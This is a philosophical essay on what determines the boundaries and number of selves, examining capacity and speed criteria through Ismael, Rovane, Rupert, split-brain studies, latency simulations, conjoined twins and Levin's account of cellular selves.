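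A termite colony has a boundary too. The colony builds mounds, explores its territory and raids its neighbours, although no termite has a plan for any of this. Each termite acts on its own and influences the others. Dennett thinks most systems that appear to have a central controller work this way, including the human brain. People differ from termites mainly in telling stories about themselves. Listeners take the stories to come from a single source, which Dennett calls a "center of narrative gravity". Like an object's centre of gravity, it is useful for making predictions, but it is not a part that anyone could find by looking inside.

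Jenann Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that there is no inner spectator, that the brain pieces its self-portrait together from many sources, and that much behaviour needs no central control. But she argues that the self-portrait has a function. To show what that function could be, she uses an example Dennett suggested, a ship that steers by a map.

The ship's crew take sightings and instrument readings, and a chain of calculations turns these into a position, which a computer marks on a map of the surrounding waters. The computer compares the position with the destination, weighs alternative routes and issues an order, such as to head north at a certain speed. The crew carry out the order, moving the ship, then take new readings, and the cycle repeats. Ismael supposes that the crew are automatons who follow orders without understanding them, so nobody on deck knows where the ship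 is. That information exists only on the map, and from there it controls where the ship goes.

Ismael uses the ship to separate three kinds of system. In a self-organising system, such as the termite colony, information runs from each sensor to its own motor, and order emerges from many such channels side by side. In a navigating system, the channels meet in a map that includes the system itself, and the results of deliberation drive the motors. In the human mind, as she understands Dennett's view, the channels also meet and deliberation occurs, but its conclusions only feed the story that the person tells. She doubts that evolution would have maintained, for that purpose, machinery that demands so many resources. She admits that Dennett is inconsistent on this point, since he elsewhere gives the same machinery a large part in self-control.

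Two robot vacuum cleaners show what a map adds to coordination. The first turns right whenever it bumps into something. Its wheels, brush and bumper work together well, but it does the same thing at every wall. The second keeps a map of the flat with its own position and battery level marked. After the same bump at the kitchen wall, it turns right if the battery is full and left if the battery is low, because the charger is in the hall. As Ismael puts it, a self-model lets a system change its responses when its situation changes, whatever stimulus it is receiving. It can use information gathered yesterday in another room and head for a target its sensors can't yet detect.

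Ismael describes three kinds of unity. *Synthetic unity* comes from putting information from different sources into one frame of reference, as detectives do when they work out that the bang one witness heard and the flash another saw were the same event. *Univocity* comes from settling conflicts between sources so that the whole has one position. The US Supreme Court, for example, has no opinion of its own until a procedure produces one from the opinions of its nine justices. A system has *dynamical unity* when its parts act on that single position.

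A termite colony could match the third of these in its results, since its members end up building one mound. But the colony has no position of its own that someone could fault. Ismael, in *On Being Some-One*, a draft of a later book chapter, points out that justices may disagree with each other without any fault, whereas a court that both affirms and denies a claim has gone wrong.

In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) calls systems with this kind of central deliberation self-governing. A person deliberates by weighing her drives and appetites against each other and against her larger aims, then judging what is best for her as a whole. Ismael doesn't think deliberation has to produce every action. Much of what people do is routine, and it counts as theirs because deliberation could take control of it, which is not true of digestion.

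Of these proposals, Ismael's most clearly explains what "as a whole" means in the capacity criterion. A system reasons as a whole if it pools information from its parts and uses the result to control them. The vacuum cleaner with the map does this in a small way, but it lacks what Ismael calls a voice, which requires a language in which the system can attribute thoughts to itself.

Timing still matters in her account, because a self-model has to be recent enough to act on. With an hour-old position, the ship might cross the open ocean safely, but in a harbour it would run aground even if its deliberation were flawless.

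### Two equally clever robots

Suppose an engineer builds two identical robots. Each can plan a route, check whether the plan serves its aims and describe its own abilities accurately. They work in different warehouses and never communicate. They are two agents, but their cognitive capacities can't be what makes them two, because both robots have the same capacities, and a list of those capacities wouldn't show how many robots there are.

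The general argument is a reconstruction, though a criticism of Rovane by the philosopher Tim Bayne comes close to it:

1. A capacity such as reflection is always the capacity of some system.
2. Before we can ascribe it to a system, we have to know which parts belong to that system.
3. If we know which parts make up each system that reflects, we already know how many such systems there are.
4. So capacity cannot by itself fix how many selves there are.

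The same robots illustrate the problem of boundaries. Suppose each has a planning board and a memory board that communicate by radio. The engineer brings the robots into one warehouse and retunes the radios so that each planner uses the memory in the other body. There are still two equally capable reasoners, but each now has parts in both bodies. Changing the radio links moved the reasoners' boundaries without changing their capacities.

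As it stands, the argument moves too quickly from what we must know first to what makes a system one self. An electrician who sees a bulb light up learns that certain wires form a closed circuit. She didn't have to know beforehand which wires they were, because only some sets of wires can carry a current. Similarly, a defender of the capacity criterion could look for the sets of parts that can reflect as a whole and count each set as one self. After the retuning, the left-hand planner and the right-hand memory can plan a route together and remember it, while the two boards in the left-hand body can't.

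This reply is good, but it concedes that the capacity used to count selves depends on a connection, since the planner and the memory can reflect together only because information passes between them. The defender also needs a rule for choosing between overlapping candidates, because if a planner and a memory can reflect, so can a planner, a memory and a wheel. Part of the objection therefore stands, because reasoning ability alone doesn't determine where one reasoner ends and another begins. The speed criterion has the same difficulty with shared goals.

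### Letting commitments draw the boundary

Suppose the left-hand robot believes that a bridge will bear its weight and the right-hand robot believes that it won't. If the robots are one self, that self has contradictory beliefs and ought to resolve them, whereas two selves would merely disagree. Rovane would decide whether they are one self or two by asking what they are committed to. In a passage quoted in Bayne's (2000) review of her book *The Bounds of Agency*, she says that thoughts belong to my point of view if "I ought to take them into account in my deliberations". On her view, the standard of rationality creates the boundary of the self, so we can apply the standard before we know where the boundary is.

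Bayne objects that this is circular. If he asks which thoughts he ought to take into account, the answer is those within his own rational point of view, but that point of view consists of the thoughts he ought to take into account. In the robots' case, each can perfectly follow the instruction to remove contradictions from its own beliefs while they remain two selves, and the pair could follow it equally well as one self.

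The best reply on Rovane's behalf is that a commitment is an event. Neither robot had a duty to settle the disagreement about the bridge before they took on a joint project, but both have that duty once they undertake to cross the bridge as a convoy with a single plan. This reply avoids the circularity because what they undertook is an established fact, and it fits Rovane's emphasis on projects that unify.

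It also raises two problems. If each robot made the commitment, there were already two agents, so the commitment did not draw the boundary between them. The robots can also honour it only if each can find out what the other believes. If their radios failed for a year, they would still be committed to one consistent set of beliefs while acting on opposite ones. Rovane could call them one person who is doing badly, like someone with a terrible memory. But someone with a terrible memory can still coordinate their movements well enough to walk across a room, while the robots would share only their commitment for that year.

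Bayne raises a separate difficulty about thoughts that have no bearing on any others. A tune running through someone's head doesn't usually give her a reason to believe or do anything, so it is hard to say whose tune it is on Rovane's account. Locke's account avoids this difficulty because the tune belongs to whoever hears it.

### Rupert's measure of contributing together

Robert Rupert starts from the practice of cognitive science, where psychologists explaining how someone plays chess distinguish a lasting set of mechanisms in the player from passing causes, such as the position on the board. *What Is a Cognitive System?* (Rupert 2019) proposes that the lasting set consists of the mechanisms that regularly contribute together, in overlapping combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. *Cognitive Systems, Predictive Processing, and the Self* (Rupert 2021) identifies this set with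 the cognitive self.

His measure uses conditional probabilities (how likely one thing is given another). The first step, for each kind of intelligent behaviour, is to take every group of two or more mechanisms and work out how likely some of its members are to contribute given that the rest do. The next is to rank all these probabilities, find the natural gap between high and low ones, and discard those below it. The last is to count how often each mechanism appears in the remaining probabilities. A second gap should separate mechanisms that appear often from those that appear rarely, and the frequent ones make up the system.

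Rupert calculates that four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour already give 50 probabilities, so this invented example uses only pairs. A household robot has a planner, an arm and a camera, and sometimes picks up a corkscrew. It has sorted parcels ten times using its planner, arm and camera, and opened bottles ten times using those three and the corkscrew. It has laid the table twenty times, always using its planner and arm, but it used its camera for only ten of those because the lights were off for the rest.

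When the robot lays the table, the probability that the arm contributes given that the camera does is 10 out of 10, or 1. The probability that the camera contributes given that the arm does is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Every other probability in the example is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the gap can go between 0.5 and 1. Each probability of 1 then gives one point to both mechanisms in the pair.

| Task | Planner | Arm | Camera | Corkscrew |
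|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opening bottles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Laying the table | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 12 | 6 |

The corkscrew scores as high as any other mechanism when there is a bottle to open, but it scores zero on every other task, so it falls below the gap. The camera still counts as part of the system, even though the robot can lay a table without it. With so few mechanisms the gap means little, but every new task that doesn't involve the corkscrew would widen it. The measure doesn't depend on where a mechanism is, and Rupert allows that a phone could be part of someone's cognitive system if it helped her with enough different tasks.

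Rupert designed the measure to settle whether tools belong to a person's mind, and it works well for tools such as corkscrews. The two identical robots are a harder case. His first step is to take "an organism at a given time", which supplies one of the boundaries we are looking for. Suppose we skip that step and include the planners, arms and cameras of both robots, after each robot has sorted parcels ten times on its own. Every probability is 1 within each robot and 0 between them. But the procedure counts each mechanism's appearances and doesn't record which mechanisms appeared together, so all six score 4. With no gap between their scores, the last step places all six in a single system.

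A fairly simple repair is to sort mechanisms into clusters with high probabilities among themselves, instead of ranking them by score. This separates the robots, as it should. Rupert himself sometimes describes the probabilities as clustering. He might also defend the original first step. *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* argues that experimenters who record which subject produced which response are only indexing their data to an organism, without any further theory of persons. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where nobody doubts which subject responded, but it wouldn't help once the engineer had retuned the radios.

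Clusters can still mislead, because the measure doesn't require mechanisms to affect each other. Rupert makes this point in reply to Andy Clark, who worried that a mind made of isolated modules would fail the test. Rupert notes that two people's donations to a charity can be correlated though neither person influences the other. Similarly, if both robots lift opposite ends of a sofa whenever a bell rings, and lifting the sofa counts as one piece of behaviour, the mechanisms in one robot contribute every time those in the other do. If the robots do everything else separately, those other tasks will keep them in separate clusters, as other tasks did with the corkscrew. But if a timetable of bells governed everything they did, the measure would count them as one system even if they had never exchanged a signal, much like the two probes that mapped the sky from a plan made before launch.

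It is doubtful whether this is a capacity account. Capacity plays a role, since only intelligent behaviour counts and Rupert cares about overlapping combinations because they make flexible behaviour possible. But neither the mechanisms nor the whole needs to reflect or contain a self-model. Rupert resists identifying the self with the part of the mind that models itself or tells its story, because there are many self-models and they work in tandem with everything else. It is not a speed account either, because the calculation does not include latency. He leaves open whether his measure defines integration or only detects it, as a thermometer detects a fever. On his account, capacity determines the kind of behaviour a self must produce, and patterns of joint contribution determine which parts belong to the self. Someone who pressed the ascription objection could accept all of this.

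### Infants and lobsters

A three-month-old seems to be a single agent, although she has no desires about her desires and no commitment to making her beliefs consistent. When she is hungry, she turns her head, roots for the breast, grips and sucks, and she cries if no milk comes. Frankfurt classes young children as wantons, and Dennett notes that people deny infants personhood, or at least important elements of it. Neither suggests that an infant is several agents, or no agent at all. A lobster also seems to be a single agent, since it doesn't eat its own claws, yet it will never reflect on anything.

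The baby's head, hands and mouth already work together, so the ability to reflect that she will acquire in a few years can't be what makes them do so. Appealing to a future ability also doesn't help with the lobster.

A more promising reply lowers the requirement to some representation of the creature's body and surroundings, which lobsters might have. The biologist Michael Levin, who grades selves by the size of the goals they can pursue, requires even less. But the less a capacity criterion requires, the harder it is to distinguish from the speed criterion, because an animal may need roughly that much representation of its body and surroundings just to coordinate its limbs.

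The remaining option is to say that reflection was never meant to explain why a creature is one agent. It explains what makes an agent's motives and actions her own in the fuller sense that matters for praise and blame, which is also what Korsgaard's deliberative standpoint explains best. Ismael's test for distinguishing what a person does from what her body does also concerns this kind of ownership. Applied to infants, the test gives an odd result. A baby has no deliberation that could take control of her reaching, so her reaching would count as something her body does, like digestion, even though she reaches for a rattle because she has seen it and her digestion doesn't respond to the rattle.

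## Divided and joined brains

An infant's nerves connect her head, hands and mouth from the start, so she can't show what would happen if the signals between them slowed down. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, the novelist and former marine biologist Peter Watts begins with the finding that consciousness involves groups of neurons firing in step across distant parts of the brain. He then turns to patients whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, who by his account each end up with two conscious entities that develop different tastes, opinions and even religious beliefs. He infers that "consciousness is a function of latency". When signals take too long to cross the brain, a single consciousness breaks up, or in his words, "'I' decoheres into 'we'".

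Watts's claim is about the unity of consciousness. It bears on the unity of agency only if each fragment would also pursue its own goals, which he seems to assume when he gives each one its own opinions. He also doesn't separate latency from bandwidth. After the operation, he says, the hemispheres have to communicate "the long way around", through the lower brain, and can no longer use a "fat high-bandwidth pipe". If the operation divides consciousness, we can't tell whether the longer delay or the lower bandwidth is responsible.

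### What split-brain patients can and cannot do

The corpus callosum is a band of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Doty (2003) notes in *Unity from duality* that this is about a hundred times as many fibres as carry all visual information from the eyes. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. The hemispheres then remain connected only by structures deeper in the brain and, in some patients, by a few smaller bundles of fibres.

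In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and it receives whatever lies to the right of where the eyes are looking. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives whatever lies to the left. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side for about a tenth of a second. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* explains that the flash is too brief for the patient to move her eyes and let the other hemisphere see the picture too.

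de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers on both sides of the debate, describe a famous patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he had no idea why. Touch produces similar results. According to a UC Santa Barbara news release, a patient told to use the comb in their left hand will run it through their hair, although patients like this typically can't name what that hand is holding.

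When the hemispheres appear to combine what they know, they may only be taking turns controlling the body. A patient called JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) points out that when the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then put a dog on top of it. JW never drew a hot dog. Apparently each hemisphere drew the word it had seen, so the two words were combined only on the paper.

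Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga concluded from results like Joe's that each hemisphere had its own consciousness. But outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behave like anyone else and say they feel unchanged.

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the classic picture with extensive tests of two patients, DDC and DDV. The patients had to detect dots and shapes, locate them, match their orientation, and match or name pictures. They answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. Their accuracy often depended on where the picture appeared, but not on how they answered, even when they were confident of their answers. For instance, they could say that something had appeared on the left, though the hemisphere that speaks should not have seen it. Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that both patients also told the researchers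 they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body.

They could not, however, compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto, Neville and colleagues conclude that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious agent. De Haan and colleagues compare such an agent to someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of step. Yair Pinto estimates in *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) that the hemispheres still exchange perhaps one bit per second, less than two people in conversation. If he is right about the estimate and the single agent, a single consciousness can survive the loss of nearly all the bandwidth between the hemispheres, and Watts is wrong about his main example.

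### How the separated hemispheres coordinate

The two hemispheres might produce unified behaviour in several ways. Structures below the cortex may carry information between them. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side, so that whichever hemisphere saw a target can direct either hand to point to it. Or one hemisphere may signal the other through the body, for instance by moving the eyes or face very slightly, which researchers call *cross-cueing*.

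Volz and colleagues describe a patient, LB, who seems to have discovered a way for one hemisphere to signal the other. When a number from 2 to 9 appeared on his left, he could say which it was, but larger numbers took him longer. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". His speaking hemisphere did the counting, and the hemisphere that had seen the number somehow signalled it to stop. In an easier test with only two possible numbers, he and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to answer when the number was on the left. The experimenters could not tell whether the stop signal travelled through LB's muscles or through the lower parts of his brain.

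Volz and colleagues think the 2017 results might have a similar explanation. A small eye movement could easily indicate where a picture is, but not what it shows, and they think the results fit this pattern. But the 2017 abstract reports recognition well above chance for identity as well as location, whichever way the patients answered. Response times might settle the dispute, since passing information through the body should take longer. Pinto's group found no significant difference between the hands when patients reported a target's location, but Volz and colleagues object that the group published no times for the spoken answers.

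Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, reply that cross-cueing probably can't carry more than one bit. But LB's counting picked out one of eight numbers, which is three bits, though he needed time to do it. Pinto and colleagues add that patients have little reason to learn cross-cueing, because in everyday life they can move their eyes to show both hemispheres the same scene. Volz and colleagues think that having to avoid sudden obstacles while driving would be a reason to learn it.

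The 2023 paper also describes two new experiments with DDC. In the first, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but he was guessing when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of those trials, compared with 21 per cent when both shapes were on one side. He also said that having a shape on each side made the task easier. This supports Minsky's suspicion that feeling unified is weak evidence of being unified.

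In the second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle on one side and, after a pause, a question mark or an X. He had to name the shape if he saw the question mark and answer "X" if he saw the X. He was right on 80.8 per cent of trials when the two symbols were on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. Pinto, Villa and colleagues propose that the operation destroys a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres but leaves a slow, deliberate one, which may carry something like the concept of a square rather than its appearance.

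The evidence for this second route is weaker than those percentages suggest. On trials that ended with a question mark, DDC was right 68.7 per cent of the time when the symbols were on opposite sides and 58.7 per cent when they were on the same side. Someone who had forgotten the shape could still get half of these right by guessing between a square and a circle. With about 48 trials of each type, 58.7 per cent is hardly better than guessing, although 68.7 per cent is. Little information had to cross between the hemispheres, either. When the symbols were on opposite sides, the speaking hemisphere had seen one of them and needed only a yes-or-no signal about the other, which LB could evidently pass. Pinto, Villa and colleagues doubt that DDC did the same, because a patient would notice such a strategy and they have never heard one mention it, but LB did mention his.

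Experiments on monkeys give better evidence that the lower brain helps to coordinate the hemispheres. Doty describes macaques that had to remember one to six pictures, divided between their separated hemispheres. When the experimenters later tested one hemisphere, its speed depended only on how many pictures it had seen, but its accuracy depended on how many the two hemispheres had seen in total. The hemispheres seem to have drawn on some limited resource that they still shared. In another experiment, the two hemispheres saw pictures that called for opposite responses. The animals did not freeze, and Doty says the hemispheres reached some accommodation in how they controlled the systems below them. Korsgaard thinks two hemispheres with one body would need this kind of settlement.

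### One centimetre of corpus callosum

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, studied four patients from a newer group. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them (NR, TJ and LJ). In the fourth, BT, they had left about a centimetre of the splenium, the region at the back. Anatomists mostly associate the splenium with vision, so the researchers expected BT to have trouble with touch and other tasks.

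The tests were simple enough to do at a bedside. The table gives the number of correct answers on tasks that required information to pass between the hemispheres.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no result |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

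The three patients with complete cuts did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task. TJ, for example, located all 26 touches when she could answer with the hand that the experimenter had touched. But when she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there, so the researchers stopped after one trial. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built most of the patterns quickly. Her explanation shows how someone can talk as a single self about a failure that the speaking hemisphere doesn't understand.

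BT showed no sign of disconnection on any test. Brain scans are consistent with this. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, even when only a centimetre of the splenium survived. Complete cuts disrupted this coordination throughout the brain.

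These results suggest that coordination between the hemispheres doesn't decline in proportion to lost bandwidth. Most of the corpus callosum can be lost without obvious effect, but losing the last remaining part matters a great deal. The researchers did not test BT until almost six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left had selective problems, and at least one was tested within six months of surgery. BT is also only one person, and simple tests of sight, touch and language may miss what the front of the corpus callosum does.

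The three patients with complete cuts showed the classic effects, which Bekir and colleagues take as evidence against Pinto's claim of a single agent. But Bekir's team tested them between six months and three years after surgery, whereas DDC and DDV had lived with divided hemispheres for decades. Both groups of researchers could be right about their own patients if separated hemispheres gradually learn to coordinate over whatever links remain.

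### One self or two

Philosophers have debated how many minds split-brain patients have since Thomas Nagel wrote about them in 1971. Elizabeth Schechter counts two minds and two agents, but one person. Godfrey-Smith explains that others think there is one rather disorganised mind, or that only the left hemisphere is conscious and the right is an automaton. A patient might also have one mind in ordinary life and two during experiments. Or the number might be indefinite, because an experience can belong with each of two others that do not belong with each other.

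Schechter's most striking evidence for a second agent comes from patients who interfered with experiments. The experimenter had shown something to the right hemisphere and wanted to know whether the left could describe it. The left hand then began to trace letters on the back of the right hand, and the experimenter had to say "Don't write!" Godfrey-Smith considers whether this might be a compulsion, since some people with other brain disorders have a hand that acts against their wishes. But writing on the table would have satisfied a compulsion to write, and tracing letters on the right hand was a good way to get a message to the left hemisphere.

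Tim Bayne offers a reason to treat this as evidence of consciousness as well. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, he argues that intentional action can justify calling a creature conscious even if it can't report its experiences, as people already do with a lioness tracking a gazelle. If the left hand was acting on an intention, the right hemisphere's silence doesn't show that it had no experiences. Further argument is needed to show that any experiences it had belonged to a separate subject.

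Volz and colleagues take that step partly because separated hemispheres can sometimes do two things at once. In one experiment, patients searching for a target among other patterns found it about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, but dividing the display didn't speed up people with intact brains. de Haan and colleagues caution that healthy brains also process a lot unconsciously in parallel, so parallel processing alone doesn't show two conscious subjects.

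The most obvious objection to the claim that split-brain patients contain two agents is that the patients aren't constantly in conflict with themselves. Schechter asks how we would recognise conflicting intentions in two agents who share a body. Suppose the right hemisphere wants tea and the left wants coffee. If the patient makes coffee, an observer sees one person making coffee. The shared body hides a disagreement that would be obvious if each agent had its own body and could make its own drink.

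de Haan and colleagues suggest a test that would bypass the body. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents with no preference among the options would agree only about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against a single mind. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two agents with the same upbringing and habits might often choose the same thing.

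Theories of consciousness also disagree about how many subjects a split brain contains. Integrated information theory measures how much information a system integrates, and holds that a conscious subject exists wherever this measure reaches a local peak. As de Haan and colleagues explain, the theory implies two subjects after a complete cut, because each hemisphere then integrates much more information within itself than the two integrate together. Recurrent processing theory allows one subject to have experiences that are not integrated with each other, so it is compatible with Pinto's view. The two theories disagree about the role of integration, and latency isn't part of the argument as de Haan and colleagues present it.

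Neither criterion gives a simple count of the selves in a split-brain patient. In ordinary life, both hemispheres see nearly the same things and can settle most differences in time, so the speed criterion suggests one agent. In the laboratory, the experimenter hides a picture from one hemisphere and asks for an answer before the other can pass it on. The patient fails the speed criterion for that task but still meets it for staying upright in a chair. This is a reconstruction, but it makes switching between one mind and two seem less strange, at least for agency. Schechter rejects switching because the physical disconnection is always there. But the speed criterion also depends on the task, which changes when the patient goes home.

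The operation doesn't change cognitive capacity much. Doty points out that several hundred people live fairly normal lives with only one hemisphere, so a single hemisphere can support a mind. After the cut, each hemisphere can also recognise the patient's own face in a photograph. But if these capacities were enough to make each hemisphere a self, there would probably have been two selves before surgery too. The surgeon removes a connection, so if the number of selves increases, the loss of that connection must be at least part of the reason. Schechter uses both ideas, relying on the disconnection to argue for two minds and on self-consciousness to explain why they are one person.

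### Delay between intact hemispheres

Signals between the hemispheres take time even in a healthy brain. According to *Time is of the essence* (Ringo, Doty and colleagues, 1994), a signal on an average-sized insulated fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross one way between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Doty later put a two-way exchange at 50 to 100 milliseconds or more. Thicker fibres would be faster but take up more room. Doty cites a calculation by Ringo that doubling the fibres' thickness, and so their speed, would make the brain 50 per cent larger.

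Ringo and colleagues propose that these delays make the hemispheres specialise. A task that needs many rapid exchanges between neurons will go faster if those neurons are all on one side. If similar tasks use overlapping groups of neurons, those tasks should end up on the same side too. They predict that elephants and whales, with their large brains, will also have highly specialised hemispheres.

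Ringo and colleagues supported the proposal with a simulation, which *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling* (Cipollini and Cottrell, 2013) describes and reanalyses. Each network had two halves and learned to respond to particular strings of binary digits with other strings. Signals between the halves took one time step in some networks and ten in others. After training, they cut the connections between the halves and counted how many answers were still correct. If a network could still do the task, its halves had learned to work independently.

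Among networks that had only 15 to 30 steps to produce an answer, those with the short delay did worse after the cut. Their halves had apparently relied on each other more. The difference disappeared when the networks had more time to answer.

Cipollini and Cottrell found a flaw in the design. Both halves sent signals to the same output units, and those signals were always fast, so the halves had a second way to coordinate that the experimenters did not vary or cut. When Cipollini and Cottrell ran the model without connections between the halves, one half still couldn't do the task without the other. A 2008 study by Lewis and Elman had already avoided the problem by giving each half its own output units.

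They also compared the two curves showing how performance after the cut depended on the time available. When they moved the short-delay curve nine steps later, it lay on top of the long-delay curve. Nine steps is exactly the difference between the two delays, which were one step and ten. The longer delay therefore seems to have postponed when the halves began to work together, without otherwise changing how they did so.

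This removes the evidence that long delays produce a different kind of relationship between the hemispheres. A nine-step delay could still matter, because help that arrives nine steps late may be useless if an answer is due after twenty. Ringo and colleagues claimed an effect only for such short tasks, but the shared output units make even that result hard to trust.

Evidence from real brains also fits badly with the idea that long delays make the hemispheres work more independently. People with a larger corpus callosum tend to have less specialised hemispheres, and the extra fibres are mostly thin and slow. Large brains have a wider range of delays as well as longer ones, and Cipollini and Cottrell cite a suggestion that this variety may help distant regions maintain stable rhythms together. If so, a slower connection need not destroy the synchrony that Watts thinks consciousness needs.

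Cipollini and Cottrell propose that unreliable timing matters more than long delays. In infancy, many of the fibres between the hemispheres are so thin that signals arrive at irregular times. The hemispheres may therefore develop separately at first and begin to work together when the fibres mature. To test this, Cipollini and Cottrell trained 50 networks with a ten-step delay between the halves, and added a small amount of random noise to the connections between the halves in 25 of them. The networks with noise learned more slowly, but cutting the connections did them less damage, so their halves had become more independent. Like random drift in the delay model, this noise can't be predicted.

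Specialised hemispheres are not separate selves. Their division of labour works only because they share a task, as when one cook makes the sauce and another the pasta for the same meal. People with intact brains act as one agent despite delays of 25 milliseconds or more on average fibres, so delays of that length do not divide a self into several.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Split-brain surgery cuts a link within one brain, whereas the Canadian conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan have two brains that are linked. They are joined at the head, and their brains connect at the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. In his Scientific American interview, Watts says they appear to have distinct personalities but can access each other's senses.

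The anatomy is the more secure part of this description, because doctors can see a connection on a scan. How much sensory information the connection carries can't be measured from a press interview, only with controlled tests like the ones for split-brain patients. An experimenter could show a picture to one twin, ask the other to name it, and time her answer. The test would need to use many different pictures, because twins joined at the head might feel each other's small movements, and such cues could reveal one of two possible answers as easily as they might for LB.

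If the reports are accurate, two agents can share some sensations and remain two. That would fit Schechter's willingness to count minds and bodies separately, and it would be a problem for the view that any direct link between brains merges two people into one. It would tell us little about latency unless someone measured the link's speed. Watts asks whether twins joined at the cortex instead would be one person with two bodies, or whether the delay across two skulls would keep them two people. The link's width or directness might also matter, so even that case would not distinguish his explanation from one based on bandwidth.

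### Speed mixed with other changes

The cases differ in at least four ways that could affect how many selves there are.

| Case | Latency | Bandwidth | Link | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cut | probably longer | much lower | indirect only | one |
| BT's partial cut | unknown, perhaps little changed | lower | direct | one |
| Ringo's networks | 1 or 10 steps | the same | direct until cut | shared output units |
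| Hogan twins | unknown | unknown | through the thalamus | two, joined |

A complete cut changes the first three together, because it removes the direct link and leaves routes that are probably slower and certainly carry less. DDC couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides, which suggests that slowness isn't the whole explanation. The 2023 paper mentions no time limit for his answers, so he could have waited if the information had merely been late, but he was still guessing. His memory of the shapes may have faded before the information arrived, but it's at least as likely that the remaining routes can't carry that much visual detail.

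BT's case comes closest to a test of bandwidth, because he lost most of the fibres in his corpus callosum but kept a direct link. Cutting one fibre doesn't slow the fibre next to it, though some signals may have to take a detour through the back of the brain. He seems undivided, which suggests that a self needs much less than the full bandwidth of the corpus callosum. His case doesn't show how slow the surviving centimetre could become before he had trouble.

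Ringo's simulation is the only one of the four that deliberately varied latency while keeping the number of connections the same. But its shared output units, like a shared body, let parts affect a common result without a direct link between them. Even without that flaw, networks that match strings of digits would be evidence about the division of labour, not about consciousness or goals. The Hogan twins, unlike ordinary twins, have both a neural link and joined bodies, so we can't attribute any unity they have to the speed of the link alone.

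Testing the effect of speed alone would require delaying every signal in an intact corpus callosum by the same amount and changing nothing else. Pinto says researchers have no technique even for isolating large parts of a healthy brain from each other, so this is a thought experiment. Suppose the delay could be increased gradually from 25 milliseconds to several seconds. Under the delay model, a person would first have trouble with tasks that have short deadlines and need both hemispheres, such as catching a ball with two hands, but might still be able to plan a holiday. If Watts is right, a second consciousness would appear at some point as the delay increased. The person's speech might not reveal it, because the speaking hemisphere might notice nothing, just as DDC noticed nothing when he failed to compare the shapes.

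## Cells, octopus arms and insect colonies

Living things differ enormously in how fast their parts communicate. Comparing them is useful because nobody can slow down the signals in a healthy brain to find out when one person becomes two. After an experimenter cuts a flatworm in half, its cells take hours to relay signals about the injury along the body. A honeybee swarm takes hours to choose a home, and hardly any of its members compare the options. An octopus has a large brain, but its arms do much of their work without it.

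### How far a cell's self extends

Michael Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, proposes that a self extends as far as the events it can measure and try to control. He draws this boundary in time as well as space and calls the region inside it a "cognitive light cone". A tick's region is tiny because it senses only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers a lot, but Levin doubts anyone could get it to care about something two weeks or several miles away. People work on goals decades ahead. Levin uses "goal" in the engineering sense of a state that a control loop works to reach or maintain, and he says almost nothing about consciousness.

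A cell on its own can detect only the conditions at its surface. But many animal cells have *gap junctions*, channels that let ions and other small molecules pass straight into the next cell. Ions carry electric charge, so connected cells can share a voltage as well as chemicals, and an event at the edge of a tissue can affect a cell deep inside it. Levin thinks these links create a larger self because the connected cells respond to the same information. Together they can pursue a goal that is too big for any one of them, such as a leg of the right length. The links have to be selective, because cells that share too little remain separate and those that share too much become a uniform mass in which no part can specialise.

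Embryos provide good evidence that cells can act as a unit. Normally, the cells on an embryo's left side switch on different genes from those on its right. If experimenters disrupt the signals that tell the sides apart, each side becomes "left" or "right" at random, but all the cells within a side still match. If each cell's identity were set independently, the tissue would be speckled. Levin also describes tadpoles whose eyes and jaws started out in the wrong places. These organs moved along unusual routes until they formed a largely normal frog's face, then stopped.

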